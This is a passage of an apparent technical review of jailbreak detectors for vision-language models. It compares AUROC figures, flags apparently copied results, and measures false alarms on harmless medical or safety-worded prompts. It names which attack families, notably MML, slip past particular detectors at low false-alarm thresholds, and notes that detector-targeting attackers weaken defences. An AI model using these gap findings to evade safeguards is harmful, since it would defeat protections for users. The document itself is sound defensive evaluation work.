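Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison with all 517 questions in MM-Vet v2 and many more attacks, including over 2,300 examples of MML. They left out the three detectors that use only inputs and outputs, because JailGuard in particular would have taken too long. LoD's averages hardly changed, at 0.983, 0.984 and 0.970.

Some of the other scores changed a lot. HiddenDetect's AUROC on MML with LLaVA rose from 0.327 to 0.579, and GradSafe's on FC-Attack with Qwen2.5-VL fell from 0.959 to 0.604. With 400 inputs on each side, random sampling should shift an AUROC by only a few hundredths, so something else about the attacks or the set-up must have changed. For MML, the reason may be that the larger pool includes other versions of the attack, since it has about 700 more examples than the pools for JOOD, VAJM and UMK, which came from the same source of requests.

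The larger sample therefore supports LoD's figures but makes the older detectors' figures harder to trust. It adds no new kinds of attack. In both versions of the test, every attack except HADES disguises requests from MM-SafetyBench, so the six attacks share most of their topics.

### Why an earlier version reported 0.9999

The earlier paper reported an average AUROC of 0.9999 for LoD, from a test that used harmless questions from SEED-Bench and left out FC-Attack. When Liang and colleagues used harmless questions from MM-Vet v2 instead, the averages were within 0.002 of the current paper's for the same five attacks, so the choice of harmless questions explains the gap between the two papers' results.

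It also changed the other detectors' scores. For the same attacks, JailGuard's average on LLaVA was 0.729 with SEED-Bench and 0.481 with MM-Vet v2.

### Does training on attack data hurt?

The earlier paper also tested GradSafe-Adapt, the trained version of GradSafe, to show that detectors trained on attack data do badly on unseen attacks. GradSafe-Adapt's AUROC of 0.056 on UMK with LLaVA may be a mistake. All five of its scores on LLaVA match those of the untrained GradSafe to four decimal places, and training would almost certainly have changed at least one of them. Another sign of a copying error is that the same table lists LoD's improvement over GradSafe-Adapt on JOOD, with Qwen2.5-VL, as 9.29%, which is its improvement over the untrained version. The scores beside it give an improvement of 180%.

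The scores for the other two VLMs do differ between versions, so they are more informative.

| VLM and version | MML | JOOD | HADES | VAJM | UMK | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, untrained | 0.995 | 0.915 | 0.903 | 0.987 | 0.966 | 0.953 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, trained | 0.995 | 0.357 | 0.950 | 0.990 | 0.978 | 0.854 |
| CogVLM, untrained | 1.000 | 0.452 | 0.542 | 0.904 | 0.875 | 0.755 |
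| CogVLM, trained | 0.996 | 0.544 | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.963 | 0.892 |

On Qwen2.5-VL, training reversed the ranking of JOOD attacks but made little difference for the other attacks. On CogVLM, it improved the results for four of the five attacks, with a very large improvement on HADES. The evidence against training therefore comes mainly from one attack on one VLM.

The training data also differed from the attacks, because the classifier learned from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots that contains no examples of these five image-based methods. The experiment shows that a classifier trained on toxic text can perform badly on a particular jailbreak. A fairer test of the claim would train the classifier on some image-based attacks and test it on others.

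### SelfGuard on three benchmarks

Jing and colleagues compared SelfGuard with older detectors on MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV-28K, using MM-Vet as the source of harmless inputs each time. For the two detectors that read a VLM's internals, the table also gives the parameter count of the LLaVA model they read. JailGuard used MiniGPT-4.

| Detector | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K |
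|---|---|---|---|
| SelfGuard | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.977 |
| JailDAM | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.947 |
| GradSafe, 7 billion | 0.851 | 0.680 | 0.908 |
| GradSafe, 13 billion | 0.749 | 0.413 | 0.592 |
| HiddenDetect, 7 billion | 0.827 | 0.577 | 0.833 |
| HiddenDetect, 13 billion | 0.830 | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| JailGuard | 0.471 | 0.518 | 0.803 |

SelfGuard had the highest AUROC on all three, and JailDAM came second. The results for GradSafe and HiddenDetect depend heavily on the VLM. With the larger LLaVA, GradSafe's score on FigStep fell from 0.680 to 0.413, while HiddenDetect's rose from 0.577 to 0.862. Either detector's score on one VLM may therefore not apply to another, even one from the same family.

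### Did the researchers rerun the older detectors?

Many of these figures also appear in a table by Hua and colleagues. Four rows have the same 32 figures in both tables, although one table gives them as percentages. These rows cover LlavaGuard (a VLM trained to judge image safety), a LLaVA model retrained on the VLGuard data, and GradSafe and HiddenDetect with the smaller LLaVA. The JailDAM rows also match, except on MM-SafetyBench, where its AUROC is 0.947 in one table and 0.913 in the other.

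Two groups who ran the same software separately would be very unlikely to get 32 identical results, so at least one group must have copied the figures. The common source is probably the JailDAM paper, because both groups use its three benchmarks and report the same scores for JailDAM on FigStep and JailBreakV-28K as it does. This is an inference, since neither group's main text explains where the rows came from.

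If the figures were copied, they may not be comparable with the new detectors' scores. Nian and colleagues tested JailDAM with 218 harmless questions. Jing and colleagues also used 218, the whole first version of MM-Vet, so their comparison could be sound if the attack samples match too. Hua and colleagues tested their own detectors on about 103 questions, a fifth of MM-Vet v2.

SelfGuard's own results are also slightly inconsistent. Its AUROC for the three benchmarks combined is 0.975, which is 0.002 below its lowest score on any one of them. If the harmless inputs were the same throughout, the combined AUROC would be a weighted average of the separate ones and could not be lower than all of them. The scores therefore probably come from more than one run or sample.

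### Newer attacks and harm from combinations

Jing and colleagues also ran tests that the JailDAM paper did not include, which largely avoids the problem of copied rows. They used attacks from MMJ-Bench and from Ideator, a method in which a VLM writes the jailbreaks, with 200 attacks and 200 MM-Vet questions in each test. They also used SIUO, the benchmark in which neither the image nor the text is harmful on its own.

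| Test set | SelfGuard | JailDAM | HiddenDetect, 7 billion | HiddenDetect, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMJ-Bench: FigStep | 0.984 | 0.877 | 0.875 | 0.893 |
| MMJ-Bench: HADES | 0.984 | 0.920 | 0.954 | 0.973 |
| MMJ-Bench: request-related pictures | 0.974 | 0.853 | 0.901 | 0.895 |
| Ideator: base set | 0.963 | 0.927 | 0.942 | 0.926 |
| Ideator: challenge set | 0.986 | 0.888 | 0.727 | 0.472 |
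| SIUO | 0.854 | 0.585 | 0.657 | 0.402 |

SelfGuard kept its lead throughout, by a large margin on the challenge set from Ideator. Not all of these attacks are new, though, since FigStep was already in the main comparison. On FigStep, JailDAM's score fell from 0.961 in that comparison to 0.877 here, while HiddenDetect's rose from 0.577 (with the smaller LLaVA) to 0.875. Such large changes on nominally the same attack are another reason to doubt small differences between papers.

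SelfGuard scored 0.854 on SIUO, which means it ranked the harmful input below the harmless one in about one pair in seven. On the other five sets, it did so in fewer than one pair in 25. One would expect a drop on SIUO because SelfGuard's concept score compares the image and the question with the policy separately. A rooftop photograph and a request for encouragement would both look harmless. JailDAM relies entirely on such comparisons and did little better than chance.

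SelfGuard still did much better than chance, perhaps because its mismatch score uses the image and the question together. The style of the inputs may also have helped, since MM-Vet questions mostly ask what a picture shows, whereas some SIUO prompts ask for advice or encouragement. Jing and colleagues could check this by pairing the SIUO photographs with requests that have the same style but are harmless in combination with the photographs.

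On images with optimised perturbations, SelfGuard was not clearly better than HiddenDetect, an older detector. HiddenDetect, with the smaller LLaVA, scored about 0.98 at every perturbation size, while SelfGuard's scores ranged from 0.964 to 0.999. JailDAM scored lower, from 0.789 to 0.890.

### What detection adds to a warning

Jing and colleagues also placed SelfGuard in front of three VLMs and measured how often the whole system stopped harmful requests. In this test, SelfGuard added instructions for the VLM rather than blocking inputs itself. If an input looked possibly unsafe, the instruction was to check for harm before answering, and if it looked clearly unsafe, the instruction was to refuse.

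Each system's score was its F1, which combines the share of harmful inputs it stopped with the share of stopped inputs that were harmful. One alternative was AdaShield-S, which puts the same written warning before every prompt and needs no detector.

| VLM, tested on MM-SafetyBench | No defence | AdaShield-S | JailDAM | SelfGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.442 | 0.931 | 0.975 | 0.993 |
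| CogVLM | 0.251 | 0.871 | 0.949 | 0.963 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.693 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.998 |

On the two older VLMs, SelfGuard was clearly better than a fixed warning. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the fixed warning was almost as good as SelfGuard and slightly better than JailDAM. A newer VLM may need only a reminder to refuse these particular attacks. A detector could still be useful if the warning makes the VLM refuse harmless requests that look risky, but the comparison did not test this because its harmless inputs were ordinary MM-Vet questions.

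### A simple distance beats JailDAM

The strongest reason to doubt these AUROC scores comes from an experiment by Hua and colleagues. They kept JailDAM's test and replaced the detector with standard statistical methods that contain no information about harm. They gave LLaVA 414 harmless questions from MM-Vet v2 and recorded its hidden states at layer 16. From these they calculated the mean, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how the numbers in the hidden states vary together. The score of a new input with hidden state z is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

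D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance from the mean of harmless inputs, adjusted for how much those inputs vary in each direction. For example, if their standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, an input five units from the mean has a distance of 0.5 along the first direction but 5 along the second.

Hua and colleagues also tried an even simpler score, based on distance to the three nearest harmless examples. They then repeated both methods with vectors from FLAVA, a separate model that represents images and text together, so that the detector needed no access to the VLM.

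| Detector | Source of vectors | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | LLaVA | 0.994 |
| Mahalanobis distance | FLAVA | 0.977 |
| Nearest neighbours | LLaVA | 0.964 |
| JailDAM | CLIP | 0.955 |
| Nearest neighbours | FLAVA | 0.887 |

The best of these methods, Mahalanobis, scored 0.994, well above JailDAM's 0.955, even though it has no list of harmful concepts and does not update itself during the test. JailDAM's figure may have been copied from a slightly different test, but 0.994 is close to perfect in any case.

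The likely reason is that the test is easy. The detector learns from MM-Vet v2, and all the harmless test questions come from there too, while all the attacks come from other data sets. A detector can do very well by recognising MM-Vet v2 and flagging everything else, but it would also flag harmless inputs from other data sets. Hua and colleagues found that JailDAM's AUROC fell sharply when they added such inputs.

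The same criticism applies to SelfGuard's main comparison. SelfGuard learned from questions added in the second version of MM-Vet, and its harmless test questions came from the first. Its score barely fell when the harmless questions came from SEED-Bench instead. This only partly answers the criticism, because SEED-Bench is also a set of questions about images, and Jing and colleagues did not test a simple distance measure for comparison.

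LoD's test is harder in one respect. Its harmless training questions came from GQA, a set of questions about visual reasoning, with pictures from an image generator. Its harmless test questions came from MM-Vet v2, so a detector that flagged whatever differed from its training data would raise many false alarms. LoD's ablation supports this, because its autoencoder ranked attacks below harmless inputs on raw hidden states, whereas Hua and colleagues' distance measure was nearly perfect on raw hidden states. The methods and layers also differed, but the source of the harmless inputs probably explains an important part of the gap. LoD's high score is therefore better evidence than JailDAM's that a detector can recognise harm, although it still depends on one harmless data set at a time.

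### Unseen attacks and attackers who target the detector

The attacks in all these comparisons were new to the detector, but none was designed to evade it. FC-Attack and UMK were designed to get past a VLM's safety training. Someone attacking a real service could notice which inputs it blocks and look for a jailbreak that also escapes the detector. An AUROC on unseen attacks therefore gives an idea of how a detector will handle attacks developed for other purposes, but very little idea of how it will handle an attacker who is trying to evade it.

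Detection generally weakens when attackers also target the detector. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector-based defence for Qwen3-VL-8B. Image attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time without the defence, 25.6% with it when attackers ignored the detector, and 46.8% when they also targeted the detector. This detector learned from both harmful and harmless examples, so the effect may not be the same size for LoD or SelfGuard.

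Neither LoD nor SelfGuard has been tested against such an attacker. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks that manipulate the hidden states LoD uses. Jing and colleagues did not test attacks that adjust the image and text together to evade SelfGuard, and leave these to future work. They did test perturbed images, but the perturbations targeted the VLM rather than the detector.

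## Tests on unfamiliar harmless inputs

Most of the comparisons so far took their harmless inputs from MM-Vet. Users of a real service also send X-rays, receipts, long instructions and role-play prompts. A detector that blocks many of these is of little use, even if it catches every attack.

### Why a one-class detector confuses the unfamiliar with the harmful

To judge whether an input x is harmful, a detector should compare how common it is among harmful inputs with how common it is among harmless ones. As Hua and colleagues point out, the best possible test uses the ratio of the two probabilities:

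Λ(x) = p(x | harmful) / p(x | harmless)

A one-class detector estimates only the denominator, the probability of x among harmless inputs, and flags x when that number is small. Suppose an X-ray with a question about a fracture and a FigStep image each have a probability of 0.001 among harmless inputs. Among harmful inputs, the X-ray has a probability of 0.00001 and the FigStep image has a probability of 0.05. The ratio is 0.01 for the X-ray and 50 for the FigStep image, so the full test separates them easily. A one-class detector gives both the same score because their denominators are equal.

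The denominator is also hard to estimate. The detector learns it from a few hundred examples, and inputs that are common in a hospital or a law firm may not resemble any of them.

JailDAM, LoD and SelfGuard use numbers related to harm instead of the raw input, but this helps only if unfamiliar harmless inputs produce familiar numbers. JailDAM's concept weights always add up to 1, so an X-ray must receive weight on concepts such as money laundering or racial slurs, even though it has nothing to do with them. The resulting pattern of weights may be unlike any in the training data.

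### Radiology questions and JailDAM

Hua and colleagues trained JailDAM's autoencoder on 80% of the MM-Vet questions and tested it on the remaining 20% and on attacks from MM-SafetyBench. Then, without retraining it, they added two kinds of harmless input it had not seen to the test, questions about medical images from VQA-RAD and text-only instructions from Alpaca.

| Measure | MM-Vet only | With medical questions and written instructions |
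|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.913 | 0.706 |
| Precision | 0.949 | 0.569 |
| Share of attacks caught | 0.976 | 0.945 |

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks. For every 100 attacks in the test, JailDAM raised about 5 false alarms in the first version and about 72 in the second. Part of this increase comes from the second version having more harmless inputs, which would have lowered precision even if JailDAM had flagged the same share of them. AUROC is affected by which harmless inputs the test contains but not by how many, so its fall is better evidence of a real weakness.

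The average reconstruction error was 0.099 for the MM-Vet questions, 0.158 for the attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions. On average, the medical questions therefore looked slightly more harmful than the attacks, and no threshold could have separated the two groups well.

The written instructions caused much less trouble because their errors were low, even though JailDAM had trained only on questions with images. JailDAM therefore does not flag everything unfamiliar. Whether it flags an unfamiliar input depends on how that input changes the concept weights. This is hard to predict, so an operator would have to test each kind of harmless input that users are likely to send. The AUROC of 0.706 also depends on the mixture of inputs, and would probably have been close to 0.5 with medical questions alone.

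### False alarms from detectors without training

The untrained detectors also raise many false alarms, even though they have no model of normal inputs. Hua and colleagues built a harder test with 1,000 harmless inputs: 450 VizWiz questions about photos, 250 XSTest prompts that only look risky, and 300 text prompts from a set that Jiang and colleagues used for HiddenDetect.

| Detector | VLM | Harmful inputs flagged | Harmless inputs flagged |
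|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | none needed | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA-1.6 | 79.9% | 16.8% |
| HiddenDetect | Qwen2.5-VL | 85.4% | 37.3% |
| HiddenDetect | InternVL3 | 68.7% | 57.1% |
| GradSafe | LLaVA-1.6 | 96.9% | 64.9% |
| GradSafe | Qwen2.5-VL | 85.1% | 44.7% |
| GradSafe | InternVL3 | 92.9% | 54.7% |
| JailGuard | LLaVA-1.6 | 86.0% | 35.3% |
| JailGuard | Qwen2.5-VL | 64.1% | 51.9% |
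| JailGuard | InternVL3 | 60.0% | 21.6% |

Even the best combination flagged about one in six harmless inputs. On LLaVA, GradSafe caught nearly all the harmful inputs but also flagged almost two thirds of the harmless ones. A higher threshold would have reduced both rates, but its AUROC was only 0.754, so no threshold would have separated harmful from harmless inputs well. HiddenDetect's figures for InternVL3 may contain an error, because they imply an accuracy of about 56% but the published accuracy is 62.5%.

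These false alarms have different causes from JailDAM's. GradSafe and HiddenDetect check the VLM for signs of a tendency to refuse, and an alarming word in a harmless prompt can produce the same signs. JailGuard responds to changes in the VLM's answers, and rotating a VizWiz photo can cause such changes. All these rates were measured on deliberately difficult inputs, so they overstate the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

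### SelfGuard on harmless inputs that resemble attacks

Jing and colleagues ran three controls to see which kinds of harmless input trigger their detector, SelfGuard, and competing detectors. In the first, they made MM-Vet questions atypical by adding instruction-like openings, extra length or several steps of reasoning. In the second, they rewrote each of 218 MM-Vet questions in three ways, so that the picture and question were only loosely related, the wording touched on safety, or the prompt asked for harmless role-play. The table shows the share of each set that each detector flagged.

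| Harmless inputs | SelfGuard | JailDAM | HiddenDetect, 7 billion | HiddenDetect, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical prompts | 20.2% | 34.9% | 29.8% | 26.6% |
| Loosely related picture and question | 3.7% | 30.3% | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Safety-related wording | 18.4% | 81.7% | 44.5% | 54.1% |
| Harmless role-play | 6.9% | 34.0% | 11.5% | 8.7% |

SelfGuard raised the fewest false alarms on all four sets. On the atypical prompts, it caught 99.1% of the accompanying attacks, compared with 99.5% for JailDAM, so its advantage did not come from flagging less of everything. The other three sets have no matching figures for attacks, so a more lenient threshold could explain part of SelfGuard's advantage there.

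Safety-related wording caused the most false alarms for JailDAM and HiddenDetect, and nearly the most for SelfGuard. For JailDAM, a question about how banks detect money laundering may be as close to the concept "Money laundering" as a request for help laundering money. HiddenDetect's word list includes "illegal" and "criminal", and a harmless question about the law could also activate these words in the VLM's hidden states as it processes the prompt.

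SelfGuard's low false-alarm rates on loosely related pairs and role-play are more surprising, because Jing and colleagues had trained it to treat mismatched pairs and role-play instructions as signs of attack. The harmless versions may have been milder than the artificial attacks. Or one suspicious feature may rarely be enough to push the sum of SelfGuard's three scores over the threshold. That would spare users some false alarms, but an attack with only one such feature might also get through.

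All four control sets consist of altered MM-Vet questions, and SelfGuard learned what normal inputs look like from other MM-Vet questions. The controls therefore test new wording and new combinations more than new subjects. They contain nothing as far from the training data as the medical scans that JailDAM misclassified.

### Harmless writing in a picture

The third control compares FigStep attacks with harmless XSTest prompts drawn in the same style. Jing and colleagues also ran it on HiddenDetect and repeated it with ordinary MM-Vet questions as the harmless inputs.

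| Detector | AUROC against MM-Vet questions | AUROC against harmless writing |
|---|---|---|
| SelfGuard | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| HiddenDetect, 13 billion | 0.967 | 0.592 |
| JailDAM | 0.826 | 0.545 |
| HiddenDetect, 7 billion | 0.810 | 0.170 |

JailDAM seemed to detect FigStep reasonably well when the harmless inputs were ordinary pictures, but it did little better than chance when the harmless inputs also contained text. Much of its apparent success must have come from differences between FigStep images and ordinary pictures.

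HiddenDetect with the smaller LLaVA did worse than chance. Its AUROC was 0.170, which means that it gave the harmless image the higher score in 83% of pairs. XSTest prompts use blunt words such as "kill" for harmless purposes, and these words may have produced a stronger refusal signal than FigStep's headings. The two kinds of image also came with different instructions, which may have contributed, as they may have for SelfGuard.

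### LoD on exam questions

LoD's scores stayed low on harmless exam questions from MMMU, a university-level set with images. Liang and colleagues report the average reconstruction error for each subject and the range of averages across the attack methods. The last column shows the working threshold they had set for each VLM.

| VLM | Art | Computer science | Mathematics | Attacks | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
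| LLaVA | 0.029 | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.480 to 0.897 | 0.253 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.062 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.382 to 0.834 | 0.335 |
| CogVLM | 0.033 | 0.078 | 0.105 | 0.225 to 0.539 | 0.207 |

On each VLM, questions in every subject scored far below the attacks on average. This is much better than JailDAM's result on medical questions, and it suggests that an unfamiliar subject alone does not trigger LoD. The averages were at least 1.6 standard deviations below the threshold, so LoD would probably have flagged fewer than one in ten of these questions, though Liang and colleagues do not give the actual share. Averages can hide a few very high scores, which matter most when an operator wants almost no false alarms.

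LoD is most likely to raise false alarms on harmless commands phrased like those in AdvBench and on harmless questions that contain alarming words. The exam questions in art and mathematics include neither. XSTest prompts paired with suitable pictures would be a harder test, as would harmless role-play.

### What classifiers on hidden states learn

*False Sense of Security* gives a reason for such a check. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that probes, which are classifiers applied to a model's hidden states, relied on sentence patterns and alarming words in text-only models. The probes' accuracy was above 98% on familiar data sets but, according to the paper, 15 to 99 percentage points lower on others.

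The probes' accuracy fell by 56 to 99 points on the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, but by only 4 to 21 points on Dolly, a set of ordinary harmless instructions. They flagged between 5% and 21% of the Dolly instructions. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from missed harmful requests. The probes raised far more false alarms on harmless prompts that resembled the harmful training data, such as harmful requests that the researchers had rewritten to be harmless.

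Further controls tested whether a different design would have avoided the problem:

- Probes on the first, middle and last layers all had the same weakness. Their accuracy was 94% or higher on familiar data and between 23% and 46% on AdvBench.
- Three types of classifier, including a small neural network, reached 99% on familiar data. On the harmless rewrites, their accuracy was only about 23% to 30%.
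- Probes did about equally well on models with and without instruction and safety training, so they did not depend much on what a model had learned about refusal.
- When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, three of the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on AdvBench and HarmBench, and at least 99.8% of the time on harmless instructions.

The last result shows that the models could recognise the harm. The probes had learned an easier way to separate the training data, which did not require this ability.

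It is uncertain how far this applies to VLMs. Using many layers may protect LoD less than it seems to, because the middle-layer probes did not do much better than the others. In LoD's favour, Liang and colleagues used the same image generator for the harmless and harmful training inputs, so the classifiers could not separate them by picture style alone. LoD's success on attacks worded unlike AdvBench also suggests that it is less prone to missing attacks than the probes are, but it may have an unmeasured problem with false alarms.

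Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about images in *Omni-UBench*, a benchmark for guards that accept text, images, audio and video. They replaced the questions accompanying harmless pictures from a general test called MME with instructions typical of jailbreaks, such as a request to list the steps of the activity shown. The combined inputs were still harmless. MultiGuard, a classifier trained on a multimodal model's internal representations, flagged almost none of the MME inputs with their original questions but 84% of the pictures with the new instructions, so the wording of the text determined the result.

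Most of the models in this test were large language models that judged the input in words, and none, including MultiGuard, was a one-class detector. On average, the 15 models flagged 46% of these harmless inputs. Fine-tuning Qwen3-Omni-30B as a guard raised its score on jailbreaks by 21 points but also increased its false alarms on these inputs from 25% to 47%. OmniGuard flagged only 2% or 3% of the harmless inputs, but it caught fewer than one MML attack in ten. Oversensitivity to the style of a prompt therefore affects guards that have learned from harmful examples as well as one-class detectors.

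### Why a high AUROC can hide the cost

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would block too many users. Liang and colleagues also measured how many attacks each detector caught when it was allowed to flag at most 1% of harmless inputs. The table gives the average over their six attacks.

| Detector | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoD | 48.7% | 76.4% | 71.7% |
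| GradSafe | 9.0% | 64.7% | 17.6% |
| HiddenDetect | 26.5% | 13.5% | 12.4% |
| CIDER | 4.7% | 7.8% | 2.4% |
| JailGuard | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| MirrorCheck | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

LoD still performs best on each VLM, but on LLaVA it misses half the attacks despite an average AUROC of 0.982. Results on LLaVA vary far more from attack to attack than the AUROC figures indicate.

| Attack | LoD's AUROC | Attacks caught at 1% FPR |
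|---|---|---|
| HADES | 0.999 | 98.0% |
| VAJM | 0.996 | 79.7% |
| FC-Attack | 0.990 | 47.7% |
| UMK | 0.976 | 22.3% |
| JOOD | 0.967 | 44.3% |
| MML | 0.965 | 0% |

An AUROC of 0.965 means that, on average, about 3.5% of harmless inputs score higher than an MML attack, or 14 in a test with 400 harmless inputs. An FPR of 1% allows four false alarms, so the threshold must be above at least ten of those 14. If the MML attacks all have similar scores, the threshold will be above all of them too.

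LoD catches far more MML attacks when its threshold allows more false alarms. At the threshold Liang and colleagues used, which flags about 10% of harmless inputs, LoD had an F1 of 0.955 on MML attacks against LLaVA. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, this F1 means LoD caught at least 91% of the attacks. An operator using LoD can therefore stop almost all MML attacks or keep false alarms at 1%, but not both. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, GradSafe caught 48% of MML attacks on LLaVA and all of them on CogVLM, but it did badly on most other attacks against those two models.

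SelfGuard also misses more attacks when its threshold is raised to reduce false alarms. Jing and colleagues tested it at different thresholds, and the precision and recall they reported match whole numbers of inputs if there were 218 attacks. On that assumption, SelfGuard caught all 218 at the lowest threshold and raised 74 false alarms. At the threshold with the best F1, it caught 200 and raised 12. At the highest, it caught 150 and raised two. If the test also had 218 harmless inputs, as most of their other tests did, the last result corresponds to catching 69% of attacks at an FPR of about 1%, though two false alarms are too few to estimate the FPR precisely.

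### One million prompts

Suppose a service that uses LoD to protect LLaVA receives 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless prompts. Assume the attacks are split equally among the six tested methods and the harmless prompts resemble those in MM-Vet v2.

| FPR | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 487 | 513 | 9,990 | 4.6% |
| 10% | at least 900 | at most 100 | 99,900 | about 1% |

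With an FPR of 1%, only about one alarm in 22 is correct. The looser threshold catches nearly twice as many attacks but produces ten times as many false alarms. In general, if π is the share of prompts that are attacks, the share of alarms that are correct is

π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

With π = 0.001 and a TPR of 48.7%, the FPR must be about 0.05% for half the alarms to be correct. Researchers cannot establish such a low rate with a few hundred inputs. A detector with a true FPR of 0.7% has about a 6% chance of raising no false alarms on 400 harmless inputs. Setting the threshold is harder still. Liang and colleagues set theirs with about 100 held-out inputs, which is enough for a rough estimate of the 90th percentile, but an estimate of the 99th would depend on the one or two highest scores.

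The assumption about harmless traffic matters just as much. If 5% of a million harmless prompts had safety-related wording and SelfGuard flagged 18.4% of these, they alone would cause about 9,200 false alarms. JailDAM, at a rate of 81.7%, would raise about 41,000. A small group of unusual but legitimate requests can therefore produce more false alarms than all the ordinary traffic. These false alarms would often affect the same people repeatedly, such as nurses asking about scans or lawyers asking about fraud.

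The assumption about attacks is also generous, because attackers who learned that MML evades detection would use it more often. At an FPR of 1%, LoD would catch none of these MML attacks.

### What should happen after a flag

The harm of a false alarm depends on what the operator does with flagged inputs. If the service blocks them all, each false alarm is a refused request, and each missed attack reaches the VLM, which may still refuse it. With the figures above, an FPR of 1% would mean refusing almost 10,000 harmless requests to stop 487 attacks. This might be acceptable for a service where one harmful answer could do great damage, but probably not for a general chat assistant.

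A second check lets the operator use a looser threshold without refusing every flagged input. LoD could flag 10% of harmless prompts, for example, and a slower guard could examine only the flagged inputs. How much this helps depends on how often the guard also blocks the harmless prompts that LoD flags. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GuardReasoner-VL blocked 11% of ordinary harmless requests written in images, but 81% of those chosen to look risky. If the 99,900 prompts that LoD flagged by mistake were ordinary, this guard would still block about 11,000 of them. If they all looked risky, it would block about 81,000. The guard can also clear real attacks. Jia and colleagues found that GuardReasoner-VL hardly reduced the success of MML, so many MML attacks that LoD had caught would probably get through.

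The VLM itself can act as the second check. Jing and colleagues, for example, had SelfGuard add a warning to doubtful prompts instead of blocking them. With LLaVA-1.5, the system stopped 98.6% of MM-SafetyBench attacks and refused no harmless MM-Vet questions. AdaShield-S, which uses a fixed warning, stopped 99.4% of the attacks, but 13% of the inputs it stopped were harmless. A false alarm therefore does less harm when the VLM can still answer the question. The method should be weaker against attacks that the VLM doesn't recognise as harmful even after a warning.

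An operator can also let flagged prompts through and record them. No user loses an answer, but the service gives harmful answers whenever an attack succeeds, so this suits cases where later action is still useful. The operator can also use the records to judge an account by many prompts instead of one. At an FPR of 1%, someone who sends 100 ordinary prompts will trigger about one flag, while someone who tries 100 attacks spread evenly over the six methods will trigger about 49. These two users are much easier to tell apart than they would be from one prompt each. But this works only if false alarms are spread fairly evenly among users. A radiologist whose scans all score as unusual could trigger as many flags as an attacker. Someone who used only MML against LoD would trigger none, so the records would not reveal the attacks.

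## Detectors that also learn from harmful examples, tested on held-out attack families

A one-class detector confuses unfamiliar harmless inputs with attacks because it has no information about what attacks look like, so an obvious remedy is to train it on some. Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), SALLIE and JailNeurons all learn from harmless and harmful examples, including real jailbreaks, and are then tested on other attacks. This puts them in grade 4, which only just counts as "without training on specific attacks". All three use the VLM's hidden states, so they need white-box access.

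### How RCS chooses a layer and compresses it

RCS uses the hidden state of the prompt's last token at one layer. Hua and colleagues choose the layer using SGXSTest, a set of 100 pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmless and one harmful. For example, a pair might contain a question about how to "snipe" the best deals on a shopping site and another about how to snipe a person there. The two prompts share their topic and wording, so a layer that separates them is probably responding to harm rather than style.

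For each layer, Hua and colleagues measure how wide a gap a linear classifier can leave between the two groups, how tightly each group clusters, and how far apart the group averages are relative to the spread within each group. They put these measures on a common scale and average them into one score. The best layers were 14 to 16 of LLaVA's 32. Across all layers, the score's correlation with detection performance was above 0.8. Unpaired prompts led to a similar choice of layers, between 16 and 20, so an operator could do without carefully matched pairs.

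A hidden state in LLaVA has 4,096 numbers, too many to model reliably from 2,000 training examples. A small network g, the projection, reduces them to 256. Its training has two goals:

L = L_dataset + 5 · L_separation

L_dataset pulls examples from the same data set together and pushes different data sets apart. This lets different kinds of harmless input keep their own regions instead of forcing them into one, although it also rewards the detector for recognising data sets, which is how some detectors got inflated scores. L_separation pushes the average harmless and average harmful example apart until they reach a set distance. Without L_dataset, the AUROC of one version of RCS fell from 0.969 to 0.892, and without L_separation it fell to 0.880.

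### Two ways to compare distances

RCS has two versions, which differ in how they measure distance. Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD) computes a mean μ_d and covariance Σ_d for each training data set d. If z is the projected hidden state of an input and D is the Mahalanobis distance, the score is

s_MCD = min D(z, μ_d, Σ_d) over harmless sets − min D(z, μ_d, Σ_d) over harmful sets

A high score means that the input is closer to a harmful data set than to any harmless one.

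K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD) scales z to length one and compares it with individual training examples:

s_KCD = ‖z − z_harmless(k)‖ − ‖z − z_harmful(k)‖

Here z_harmless(k) is the k-th nearest harmless example, and z_harmful(k) is the k-th nearest harmful one. Hua and colleagues set k to 50 so that a few outliers cannot determine the result.

Suppose the projection has two dimensions. The harmless examples centre on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 1 vertically. The harmful ones centre on (6, 6), with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. MCD flags any input that scores above zero.

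| Input | Position | Distance to harmless | Distance to harmful | MCD score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar question | (2, 1) | 1.41 | 6.40 | −4.99 | passed |
| Question about an X-ray | (6, −4) | 5.00 | 10.00 | −5.00 | passed |
| New attack | (6, 4) | 5.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | flagged |
| Attack that resembles harmless inputs | (2, 2) | 2.24 | 5.66 | −3.42 | passed |

The X-ray question and the new attack are equally far from the harmless examples, so a one-class detector would treat them alike. MCD separates them by their distance to the harmful examples. It misses the last attack, which is far from every harmful example in MCD's training data.

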